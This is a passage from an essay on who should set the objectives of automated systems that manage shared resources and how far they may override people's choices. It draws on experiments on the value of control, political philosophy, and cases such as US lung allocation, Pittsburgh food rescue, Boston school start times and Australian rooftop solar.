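In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value keeping a decision for themselves. A participant could choose a project and put effort into it herself, or leave both to an agent. She stated the least effort the agent would have to make for her to delegate. At that level, she found keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive, and each option was a lottery with known prizes and chances. Later she put a money value on the same two lotteries, with no mention of an agent. If she had cared only about money, the two values would have been equal. In *Taking a Load Off*, Korting (2019) gives the average difference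 as 16.7%, with the delegation lottery worth more, so participants had been giving up roughly that much to keep control. The difference grew with the stakes.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated their own chance of answering a quiz question correctly and a partner's chance of answering a different one. They then chose which of the two to bet on. If they had wanted only to earn the most, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15% of expected earnings. Because the comparison uses people's own estimates, it separates the wish for control from overconfidence.

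The sums were small. In the paper's 2012 working version, whose percentages differ somewhat, the prize was $20 and participants gave up an average of between 62 cents and $1.19, depending on the method of estimation. By the stricter estimate, 18 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid to keep control, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither. Most of the effect came from close choices. When the two chances were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When they were more than 20 points apart, nearly everyone took the better bet.

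Korting designed her own experiment around remote control of air conditioners. American and Canadian utilities that offered it had enrolled an average of 9.4% of households across 32 programmes, and she wanted to know whether a dislike of giving up control could partly explain the low enrolment. Students at Cornell earned $1 for each hidden word they found in a grid of letters. They had 30 seconds, or 60 if they paid for an upgrade. The extra time roughly doubled the number of words they found, and they were willing to pay an average of $2.66 for it.

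Korting then offered them a gamble. With a chance of 80% they could buy the upgrade for $1.25, and with a chance of 20% they could not buy it at all. She asked for the highest fixed price they would rather face than take the gamble. Losing the upgrade costs such a person the same as paying her full $2.66 for it, so if she cares only about money on average, the answer should be

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53

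After allowing for people's tendency to give small chances too much weight, Korting found that participants would pay an average of 29 cents (17%) more than the money at stake justified. The extra was 53 cents (32%) when the chance of losing the option was 40%, and 59 cents (21%) when the stakes were doubled. Her cautious lower bound for the original gamble is 9%.

She also came close to testing the thermostat case. In another gamble, the unlucky 20% could still buy the upgrade, but at a higher price. Participants who think the upgrade is worth less than that price will decline it, and the result is the same as if the experimenter had withheld it. In a hypothetical question with the price set 2 cents above their valuation, 70% of participants preferred being able to decline. But when they put a value on each gamble, the difference soon shrank to nothing as the higher price rose above what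 they would pay for the upgrade. People seem to value an option they might just use much more than the act of turning down one they would never take. Korting's other explanation is that a prohibitive price feels like a ban.

All these results come from short laboratory tasks, mostly with students. Korting kept 180 participants and excluded 137 for rushing, failing attention checks, reporting that the upgrade was worth nothing to them, or giving inconsistent answers. The premium for a two-degree change in January, or for a year of working hours, could be quite different.

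Recent experiments test whether the preference persists when a machine takes over the decision. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let people delegate separately to an AI agent and to a human one. Participants used both too little even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The researchers suspect that apparent distrust of algorithms may be a general wish to decide for oneself. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations in which people could use an AI that advised them or one that acted for them. Those who preferred the adviser mostly wrote that they wanted to stay in control, although the study did not measure that motive directly.

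People may settle for a small share of control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites earlier research in which people rejected algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have a small effect on the result. In an experiment by Estache (2025), participants preferred to be paid for their own answer rather than a partner's. The preference disappeared when the alternative was an even chance of being paid for either answer. Perhaps they were content with half the control, or perhaps they had disliked depending on one particular person. Either way, a utility might lose less goodwill if it let households keep control on some evenings than if it took control every evening.

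The value of choosing also depends on the activity. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on AI agents, finds that people sometimes value taking part in an activity as well as its result. Few people enjoy operating a thermostat, but many care about how they arrange their working week. Choice at work may also benefit the employer. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* reports that autonomy raised people's performance, and not only by matching them with tasks that suited them.

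These measurements can't show whether an override wrongs anyone. A voter in a safe constituency might sell her vote for very little if the law allowed it, but it would still be wrong for someone to cast it without asking her, even for the candidate she intended to support. The experiments are better evidence of how people will react to a system than of what they are entitled to.

### Harm to others, and the systems that choice depends on

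John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to act against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. His principle would forbid a utility from lowering someone's heating because cool bedrooms are healthy. But it can strongly support overriding choices in shared systems, where one household's decision affects everyone connected.

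Suppose that, in a severe shortage, each extra kilowatt adds a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout that would leave 500,000 homes without power for four hours. The expected harm from using that kilowatt is 500,000 × 4 ÷ 1,000,000, or two hours without power for one home. The household that refuses the cut gains two degrees of warmth for three hours. It can't excuse its refusal by saying that it is unlikely to matter, because every other household could say the same. Mill also thought society could require people to do a fair share of the joint work it depends on, such as defence, and it seems reasonable to include keeping a grid running in an emergency.

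Autonomy is a further reason for restriction. On Raz's account, autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and a blackout removes light, heating, lifts and card payments. If giving up control of one appliance for three hours lets everyone keep nearly everything else, the restriction protects more choice than it takes away. Someone who cares more about autonomy than comfort could therefore accept it.

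Neither argument extends easily to a cost saving. If a household's refusal costs the utility $1.20, other customers become very slightly poorer, but Mill did not think that every loss to others justifies interference. He thought society should allow a person to win a job in open competition, for example, even though this leaves the other applicants worse off. The utility could also charge the household the $1.20, and then nobody else would lose anything. The argument from autonomy applies slightly better, because a family that struggles with its bills has more options when electricity is cheaper. But a utility can help that family directly without controlling its neighbours' thermostats.

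Both arguments are also much weaker on an ordinary winter evening, when the chance that a kilowatt causes the grid to fail might be a thousand times smaller than in the example. The expected harm would then be about seven seconds without power for one home.

Mill saw no parity between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it. A designer who agreed would leave out of the objective function what people want others to do in their own homes, and Sen's cycle would not arise for Prude and Lewd. It is hard to decide which preferences to leave out, however, because wanting one's neighbours to be warm is also a preference about other people's homes.

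### Patterns and unused powers

Nozick's own argument against central control is that a state can preserve a chosen distribution of money only by continually interfering with people's choices. He imagined a society that starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Everyone paid willingly, but the original distribution is gone. To maintain it, the state would have to keep forbidding such payments or taking money back.

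An equal cap on electricity works in the same way. In the example with three homes and a line of 10 kilowatts, the cap gave home A 3.5 kilowatts and home C 3. Suppose C's residents go out and let A's residents use 2.5 of their kilowatts. A now has the 6 kilowatts its residents wanted, and C has 0.5. The line still carries 10 kilowatts and the residents of both homes are content, but software enforcing the cap must block the transfer. A tax authority might correct such departures once a year. Software can interfere far more often, as the Zurich controller made a new plan every 15 minutes.

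Nozick's argument counts against software that maintains a particular distribution, whether it aims at equality or at the largest total, but hardly at all against a stability limit. In the example, any set of shares that adds up to 10 kilowatts respects the line's capacity, so people can trade as much as they like within that limit. The argument also assumes that people own what they exchange. Chamberlain's fans owned their 25 cents, but nobody owns a place on a crowded road or a donated kidney until some rule allocates it.

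Pettit's objection applies even if the software never acts. The owner of a new solar power system in New South Wales may go for years without receiving a shut-off command, so a count of overrides would be zero. The owner is still unfree in Pettit's sense if somebody could send the command at will. Requiring an instruction from AEMO gives some protection, though AEMO can change the thresholds for issuing one. Accurate prediction does not answer this objection, because people still depend on the operator's goodwill even when the operator always guesses what they want.

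List (2004) argued in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that a version of Sen's paradox also applies to republican freedom, because Pettit's idea of freedom is formally very similar to minimal liberalism. A designer who protects people from arbitrary power must therefore accept that they will sometimes get an outcome that all of them like less than another available one.

### A charge, a minimum or a right

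A designer could account for the loss of choice by adding a penalty for each override to the objective function. In the earlier thermostat example, a two-degree cut saved the utility $1.20 and caused discomfort valued at 60 cents. Korting's results suggest a percentage rather than a fixed sum, since the premium grew roughly in line with the stakes. Adding 17% to the discomfort brings it to 70 cents, and adding 32% brings it to 79 cents, so the software still makes the cut. A premium of that size changes the decision only when the saving is barely larger than the discomfort. The designer may also be counting the same loss twice, because the payments people ask for in surveys can already include their dislike of being controlled.

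With a fixed charge of $2 per override, the ordinary cut would cost $2.60 and save $1.20, so the software would not make it. On an evening when power is ten times as expensive, the saving rises to $12 and the software goes ahead. A large enough saving can always outweigh the charge, and the charge does not prevent the software from overriding the same household every time. It also adds no cost when the operator holds a power but does not use it.

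A protected minimum is a constraint that guarantees each person a certain level. If each of the three homes is guaranteed 3 kilowatts, the rule that maximises total value has to give them 3, 4 and 3 instead of 2, 5 and 3. The total falls from 21 points to 20, a small loss for ensuring that no home bears the whole cut. Germany, for example, guarantees a minimum amount of power for controlled devices on its grid. Above the minimum, though, the software can still override people for any gain, however small, so the guarantee protects them from the worst outcomes more than it protects their choices. A designer could instead guarantee a minimum number of decisions, such as five evenings each winter on which the household may refuse without giving a reason.

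Guarantees can also become impossible to keep. If a fault reduces the line's capacity to 8 kilowatts, the line can't supply three homes with 3 kilowatts each. The designer has to specify beforehand whether the guarantees shrink together or some homes keep theirs.

If the right to refuse sits outside the objective function, a household's refusal is final, and the software plans around it as it does the weather. In a pilot the size of Seattle's, the utility would lose 0.4 of its 2 megawatts if a fifth of the homes refused, and would have to buy that power or recruit more customers. That loss is tolerable when the aim is to save money, but in an emergency an absolute right could let a minority black out everyone, themselves included. Even Nozick left open whether rights may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

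The table compares the three for a household with its thermostat set to 71 degrees. The minimum is 62 degrees, and the right has an exception for emergencies.

| What the cut achieves | $2 charge per override | Floor of 62 degrees | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves $1.20 | No cut | Cut, but not below 62 | Cut only if the household agrees |
| Saves $12 | Cut | Cut, but not below 62 | Cut only if the household agrees |
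| Prevents a blackout | Cut, as deep as the benefit justifies | Cut, but not below 62 | Cut without agreement |

Only the right distinguishes between an evening when power is expensive and one when the supply is in danger, as the arguments from Mill and Raz call for. Its emergency exception also needs a floor, a minimum supply that each household keeps, because preventing a blackout would justify almost any depth of cut. A charge is still useful for choosing among the cuts the right permits. For instance, it could rise each time the software picks the same household, so that the cuts are spread across households.

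The emergency exception is also the weak point, because an operator who can call an expensive evening an emergency can override the right whenever respecting it costs too much. The exception should therefore depend on a physical limit that someone other than the operator can check. On the record so far, such an exception would have covered the solar cuts in South Australia's three emergencies, but Varberg Energi would have needed its customers' agreement for its cuts in Sweden.

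## Deciding who sets the objective

Several rules can satisfy the same safety limit, as in the example of the three homes on the 10-kilowatt line, and we can't determine which family should go without by measuring the line. Larger systems involve the same kind of choice. To keep demand in South Australia above AEMO's threshold, a government could pay for more batteries, pay factories to run at midday, or switch off rooftop panels. Taxpayers or customers would pay for the first two options, while the panels' owners would bear the cost of the third.

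A designer often settles such a question while writing the formula, sometimes without noticing. The Zurich controller's formula had no term for how households shared the waiting. Leaving this out was a choice of objective, whether or not anyone discussed it.

### What each group knows and whom it answers to

| Who might choose | What they know best | What they stand to gain | To whom they answer |
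|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Costs, contracts and revenue | Lower costs, higher income | Shareholders, or a council if the owner is public |
| Engineers | What the system can do, and what each weight changes | A system that runs smoothly and is easy to defend | Their employer and their profession |
| Regulators | The law, and how companies compare | Few failures and few scandals | The legislature and the courts |
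| Users | What a decision does to their own home, shift or illness | A larger share for themselves | Nobody, unless they represent others |
| Voters | Which broad priorities they can accept | Lower bills or taxes, or a service they may need one day | Nobody, though they live with the result |

Owners have the strongest claim to set the objective when users can easily leave. A restaurant can assign its tables to make the most money because a diner who dislikes the result can eat elsewhere. A household can't switch to another grid, so ownership alone is a weak reason to let a utility set the objective.

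Engineers can predict what changing a weight in the objective will do, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether the change is worth making. Regulators can compare many companies, but they get much of their information from the companies they oversee. Users know how badly a cold room or a moved shift affects them, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Voters can say whether children should come before adults for a transplant, but few could say whether a weight should be 15 or 20.

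This suggests dividing the work. A legislature names the goals and any rights the system must respect, engineers establish the limits and forecast the effects of each set of weights, and users describe the burdens. A body that the public can remove, or challenge in court, then chooses the weights and publishes its reasons.

### Why a vote does not settle the matter

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for combining people's rankings of objectives, just as it does for their rankings of outcomes. Letting everyone affected vote on the objective would be simpler, but the vote would be subject to this limit.

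Suppose the three homes vote on their three rules, and each wants as much power as it can get. Home A prefers proportional cuts, then the equal cap, then the largest total. Home B prefers the largest total, then proportional cuts, then the cap. Home C gets 3 kilowatts under both the cap and the largest total, and less under proportional cuts. Assume it breaks the tie in favor of the cap because equal limits seem fairer. Two homes then prefer proportional cuts to the cap, two prefer the largest total to proportional cuts, and two prefer the cap to the largest total. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another one.

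If the homes vote first between two of the rules and then between the winner and the third, the third rule always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result while appearing to leave it to the homes.

Many groups have preferences that produce no such cycle, and handing the choice to an expert would only replace three rankings with one. But a vote needs rules before it can be held, so somebody has to decide who votes, which options they see and how the votes are combined. Whoever decides should be answerable for those decisions too.

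### How the United States set the weights for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, has gone through this process in public. From 2005 to 2023 it gave each lung patient a score, which *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* sets out as follows:

score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1095

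W is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and P is the number they can expect to live in the first year after one. The 2 makes urgency count twice as much as survival afterwards. A patient with 100 days left and 300 expected after surgery scores 75.8, the same as a patient with 50 days left and 200 expected afterwards.

The score mattered less than it seemed to, because the network first sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the proposal to replace this system, that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one 249 miles away with a better blood match, no matter how much sicker the first patient was.

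The goals for the replacement came from federal law, which requires the network to rank patients by medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access, consider children's particular needs and place organs efficiently. The network's lung committee turned these goals into nine measurable attributes, such as blood type, height, travel distance and whether the patient had once donated an organ.

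Researchers then estimated the weights implicit in the old rules. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, considered these estimates mainly useful for showing how far the existing policy was from what people thought it should be. The estimated weight on distance was 81%. But a weight means little without the range over which it applies. The 81% figure compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and the weight is far lower over more realistic distances.

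*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of an exercise in which the network asked the public and the transplant profession to compare the goals in pairs. Participants rated how much more important one goal was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). These ratings are then converted into weights. For example, if someone rates children's access twice as important as urgency, and urgency three times as important as efficiency, the three stand in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which gives weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are rarely so consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

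The next table compares the old rules, the public exercise (with six groups of participants counted equally) and the score that the committee proposed.

| Goal | Old rules, estimated | Public exercise | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Help for patients who are hard to match | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
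| Priority for past living donors | none | 11% | 5% |
| Short distance and easy travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The old 4% weight for age favoured adults when the donor was an adult. The new weight is larger and favours children instead.

Only 196 people took part in the exercise, spending an average of eight minutes on it. Of these, 44% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey. People who had never reached a waiting list, perhaps because no doctor referred them, were unlikely to hear of it.

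The groups also disagreed in ways that reflect their positions. Staff at the organisations that recover donated organs ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. These staff also gave efficient placement more weight than any other group did. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. When participants weighed only the two parts of the old score, the general public gave 64% to survival after the transplant and 36% to urgency, almost the reverse of that score's weights. Committee members also disagreed among themselves, and OPTN (2020) records that they met to discuss their differences and repeated the exercise two days later.

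The committee then asked for simulations of ten sets of weights. Under the old rules, the model predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list. With a 10% weight on efficiency, and urgency and later survival weighted equally, it predicted 260. Counting urgency twice as heavily reduced the predicted deaths to 231, but slightly raised the share of recipients predicted to die within two years of their transplant, from 23.4% to 23.7%. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the highest combined survival. Someone who thought a death on the waiting list was worse than a death after a transplant could have chosen the other set from the same figures.

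Researchers at MIT narrowed the choice in another way. They found that raising the weight for children above 20% hardly changed how many of them received transplants, and that a weight above 10% for blood type could put easy-to-match patients at a disadvantage. This ruled out some weights and left the committee to choose among the rest.

The software multiplies each candidate's rating on an attribute, from 0 to 100, by the attribute's weight. Being a child has a weight of 20%, so a child gets 20 points and an adult gets none. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so an adult needs an urgency rating 80 points higher than the child's to make up the difference on urgency alone. A person with no training can use this comparison to judge whether 20% is too much.

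However, the equal 25% weights on urgency and survival after surgery don't show how the committee scaled each one. It made the urgency scale steeper for patients close to death, reasoning that a lost day is a quarter of the remaining chance for someone who can wait four days but a hundredth for someone who can wait a hundred. For survival after surgery, it counted every day equally.

The new score came into use on 9 March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. Valapour describes it as modular, which means that the network can adjust one component without rebuilding the others. Federal rules require the network to review its policies regularly, and in September 2023 it gave patients with blood type O more points, after early results showed that they were receiving fewer transplants than expected. The committee had been worried about overcompensating for blood type,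 but the original score compensated too little. Two years of consultation and simulation had missed this error, which showed up within six months of real use.

### Letting participants build the rule

The lung exercise collected opinions, which the committee could set aside. A project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, gave participants votes in the formula itself. The charity's dispatchers match surplus food from shops with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. Dispatchers tended to choose recipients they remembered, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

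Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation, given differences in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. Software inferred the weight each participant gave these factors and built a model that could score any recipient as the participant would. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them judged that the learned model represented them better.

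The same person could express different values when writing a rule and when comparing particular organisations. A member of staff favoured poorer areas in her written rule but gave more weight to travel time in her comparisons, because they reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model learned from her comparisons. A participant from a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule because he thought policy ought to follow from principles, although the rule predicted only 76% of his answers and his learned model predicted 90%. The network's pairwise exercise for lungs might also have produced different weights if it had asked people to write rules.

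For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings by the Borda rule, under which a recipient gets one point for each recipient ranked below it. Suppose one voter ranks three recipients a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Recipient b wins with 3 points to 2 for a and 1 for c. If c closes down, a and b tie at one point each, although neither voter's ranking of a and b has changed. Arrow's theorem implies that every method has some flaw of this kind or a worse one. With the Borda rule, whoever decides which recipients are eligible can affect which of the others wins.

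Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three staff took part, each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, while each recipient organisation's had about 3. Participants favoured staff because staff understood the whole operation. That is a fair reason, but it gives the organisation that runs the system the most power over its objective. One volunteer noticed that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, and trusted the charity less as a result.

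Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on the records of 1,760 past donations. Recipients in the lower half of the distribution received about 20% of the donations, up from 5% when dispatchers assigned them. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers faced, so a live system might improve less on the dispatchers' results.

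The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity did not have their contact details and the researchers thought recipients knew too little about how the charity operated. All but one of the participants were white. The four or five sessions over a year were demanding, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultation when nothing comes of it. The Pittsburgh participants could at least see their own group's average ranking of each recommended organisation.

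### Learning a rule from votes

Software can also search for a rule that people will vote for. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an investment game played in groups of four. In some groups, every player received 10 coins a round. In the others, one player received 10 and the other three each received the same smaller number, such as 2. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee divided it.

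Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the others each put in both of their coins. The fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The table shows three ways to divide it.

| The fund pays players | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins they put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

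The last rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they had. But the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins, when she could have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiments, equal division led people to give less over time, and richer players did not give more to a fund that paid by fraction.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, including how they voted. A second program then tested rules on these simulated players and learned which ones won the most votes. The rule it found paid players mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

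Real players then tried the learned rule and one rival, and voted on which to use for a last round with money at stake. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal division, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by fraction. When inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% against payment by fraction and so had no reliable lead. It also won 63.3% against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

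Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained on majority votes could favor the majority at the expense of the minority. In their game the poorer players were always the majority, so a majority vote tended to help them. With three rich players and one poor one, it might have hurt the poor player.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. This rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players, and the richer one soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. Overall, 57.2% of the human players preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. In this game, the majority had a practical reason to treat the minority decently, because they needed its coins. The neighbours of a household that depends on a medical device have no such reason. Koster and colleagues suggest protecting minorities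 within the objective, much as laws do. A constraint would protect them more reliably than an extra term in the objective.

They also say that their method spares researchers, who may be biased, from choosing an objective. It removes only part of that choice, because they still decided that votes should count equally, that a bare majority was enough and that the options would be ways of dividing a fund. They expressly reject "AI government" and regard the method as a way of designing policies for elected people to consider.

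In their later work, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a program for a different objective, to maximise the total money that players took home, with no votes involved. In each round the program shared out a common pool among four players, who returned as much as they liked. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to a fixed ceiling. If everyone kept their share, the pool ran dry and the game ended.

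The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Equal shares usually led to collapse, and only 5% of those games reached the fortieth round with all four players active. When each player's share depended on what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players active. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never recover. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of games.

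Under the learned rule, 65% of the games lasted, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. Players took home about 150% more in total than under proportional shares, and the money was spread more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The program excluded people who gave little but usually let them back in soon. It was also more generous when the pool was full.

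The researchers then worked out how the program behaved and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players. Players preferred this rule. The take-home total did not account for whether players understood the rule, which they also seem to have valued.

### When people reject the choice

People may not accept an official body's right to decide, even when it follows its procedures. This happened to Boston's school district in 2017, when it used optimisation software to set school start times. Start times affect transport costs because one bus can serve several schools if they open at different times. The software's designers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019) that it let the district compare trade-offs between cost and other priorities, including the health of teenagers, who tend to do badly with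 early starts.

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a new policy on school start times. The district then published a timetable that changed the hours at more than 80% of schools. Some primary schools were to open at 7:15 am and finish soon after 1 pm. Parents protested, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

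The planners had a good case for their timetable, which would have let most older pupils start later and was meant to reduce racial disparities in who had the convenient hours. Withdrawing it protected families whom the old timetable suited, but hurt pupils whose parents were less likely to be at the protests. Lee and colleagues blame the failure on planners and developers who did not consider values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. Families had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing hours, so even a timetable that was better on average would have meant an immediate loss for many.

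Families saw the new hours for their own schools only after the committee had approved the policy, which probably made things worse. Parents could easily agree that teenagers need sleep when they didn't yet know that their six-year-old would have to be at school by 7:15. The lung network, by contrast, published an interactive tool during its consultation that showed how changing the weights would reorder sample lists of patients. Boston could have published several timetables with different weights and phased in whichever one it chose.

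In Australia, a technical study by AEMO first set out its plan for a national power to switch off rooftop solar. RenewEconomy's *Why AEMO wants the power to cut off your rooftop solar* reports that 575 supporters of the campaign group Solar Citizens made submissions, which the group called "highly unusual" for such a study. Most wanted to know when and how often AEMO would use the power. Others asked it to find a more forward-looking plan for emergencies.

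AEMO replied that it would switch off panels only as a last resort, in "exceedingly rare" circumstances such as a region losing its connection to the rest of the grid. It compared this power to load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to save the rest, and noted that it could already control every large generator. By then rooftop solar was supplying so much electricity that exempting it would have left AEMO unable to control a large part of the system. The three episodes in South Australia have so far supported AEMO's claim that it would rarely use the power.

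Even so, its answer dealt with how often it would use the power, while some householders were asking whether it had chosen the right plan. Gabrielle Kuiper, an energy specialist, takes up that point in RenewEconomy's *How to make the rooftop solar emergency backstop work for consumers*. She argues that AEMO is a system operator, not a policy-making body, and that one of its later reports mentioned alternatives such as storage and higher daytime demand without examining them in detail. She wanted the government or AEMO to propose a formal rule change, which would require the rule-making commission to consult households as well as companies and to compare the options and their costs.

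Her proposal divides the work sensibly. AEMO is the right body to say how much demand the grid needs, since it has the data and takes the blame for a blackout. It is less well placed to decide whether panel owners, battery owners or all customers should pay to meet that need, because the cheapest measure for an operator may be one that somebody else pays for. The commission consulted on the subject only in 2026, after the power had been in use in South Australia for years.

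### Farmers who make their own rules

The people who use a resource can also set the objective. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that do this, including in Nepal, where farmers built and run many irrigation canals and a government agency runs others. In *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998), her colleague Wai Fung Lam compared more than a hundred systems by the condition of the canals, the supply of water and the size of the harvest. Farmer-run systems did better on all three, even after he allowed for measured differences in their surroundings.

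Ostrom's explanation, repeated in her 2009 Nobel lecture, is that the farmers meet regularly, write their own rules, appoint people to watch the canal and punish anyone who breaks the rules. They also know things an official in the capital does not, such as whose field drains fastest.

She and Roy Gardner described a side effect of engineering in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993). Farmers at the top of a canal can take water before it reaches those at the bottom. But floods damage intakes made of stones and brushwood every year, and the farmers at the top need the others' labour to rebuild them, which gives the farmers at the bottom bargaining power. A permanent concrete intake needs less labour, and water was shared less equally in systems that had one. An engineer whose objective covered only leaks and repairs would still have recorded an improvement, because that objective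 leaves out how the water is shared.

The comparison has serious selection problems because nobody assigned canals to farmers or the agency at random. Agency systems tended to be larger and were more often on the plains, where a canal may serve thousands of people who have never met. Lam could adjust for size and terrain, but it is much harder to adjust for how well neighbours got on before they dug the canal, and communities that cooperate easily are more likely to build one. Farmer-run systems that failed may also have disappeared before anyone could survey them, while an agency can keep a poor system going with public money. The results therefore show that farmers can run canals well without an agency, but they are weaker evidence that handing them an agency's canal would improve it.

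Local rule-making also has limits that better data would not remove. Owners of irrigated land may leave out labourers who depend on the harvest but have no fields. Effects can also spread, as when a fault in one district blacks out a whole power grid, though a canal's effects mostly stay in its valley. Where the effects are local, a central manager could set the total amount and let the users divide it.

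### Can the purpose determine how much freedom is left?

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, thought this boundary between the centre and its parts could be worked out scientifically. In *Designing Freedom*, his 1973 radio lectures, he argued that a large organisation fails if its parts do whatever they like. It also fails if the centre tries to direct everything, because the centre can never process all that the parts know. He concluded that the centre should restrict a part only as far as the purpose of the whole requires, so the proper amount of freedom follows once that purpose is known.

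Beer had a chance to try this in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry, and in 1971 it invited him to help manage the new state companies. The project, Cybersyn, collected production figures from factories over a network of telex machines. Software in Santiago compared the figures with forecasts and looked for unusual changes. If it found one, it alerted the factory first. If the factory didn't solve the problem within a fixed time, the alert went to the next level of management.

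This is a thoughtful way to protect local judgement, and a modern designer could copy it. But there is little evidence of how well it worked, because the military coup of September 1973 ended the system before it was complete. The telex network was useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and officials used it to find vehicles and direct supplies.

The strike also shows that Beer's derivation can't determine whether the government or the truck owners had the better claim to set the purpose. If the purpose was to keep food and fuel moving under Allende's programme, the network helped achieve it, but the truck owners rejected that purpose. Allende had a lawful mandate, since Congress had voted him into the presidency in 1970 after he finished first in a three-way race, but he had received only about 36% of the popular vote.

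How much freedom Beer's method allows depends heavily on the purpose. If a factory's purpose is to deliver 1,000 tonnes of cement a month, its workers can choose their own shifts, suppliers and methods. If the same factory, with the same people and software, has to produce every tonne at the lowest possible cost to the nation, the centre can claim a reason to make all of these choices for them.

Beer saw part of the difficulty and wanted workers to help build the models of their factories. He also designed a meter on which citizens could show how satisfied they were with the government as events unfolded. Eden Medina found in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), her history of the project, that the engineers who modelled the factories mostly consulted managers. The meters never came into national use, and even if they had, they would have shown the government that people were unhappy without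 obliging it to change anything.

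## Choosing between prices, quotas, defaults and direct control

Once someone has chosen the objective, the automated manager needs a way to change what people do. A utility that wants less demand at 6 pm can charge more for electricity at that hour, give each household a fixed amount to use as it likes, turn heaters down unless the household objects, or turn them down even if it objects. The table lists these instruments in order of how much choice they leave the household.

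| Instrument | What the person still decides | What the manager has to know | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Whether to cut back, and by how much | What extra use costs the system, and roughly how people respond | People ignore it, or only the rich can afford to |
| Quota | How to use a fixed amount | The total available, and a fair way to divide it | Shares don't match needs, and some go to waste |
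| Default with an opt-out | Whether to refuse | What most people would accept | People who object never get round to refusing |
| Control without an opt-out | Nothing, while it lasts | What each person can safely do without | Nobody can escape a mistake |

The order has exceptions. A price that a family can't afford leaves it less choice than a default it can cancel for free.

### Prices, and why people resent them

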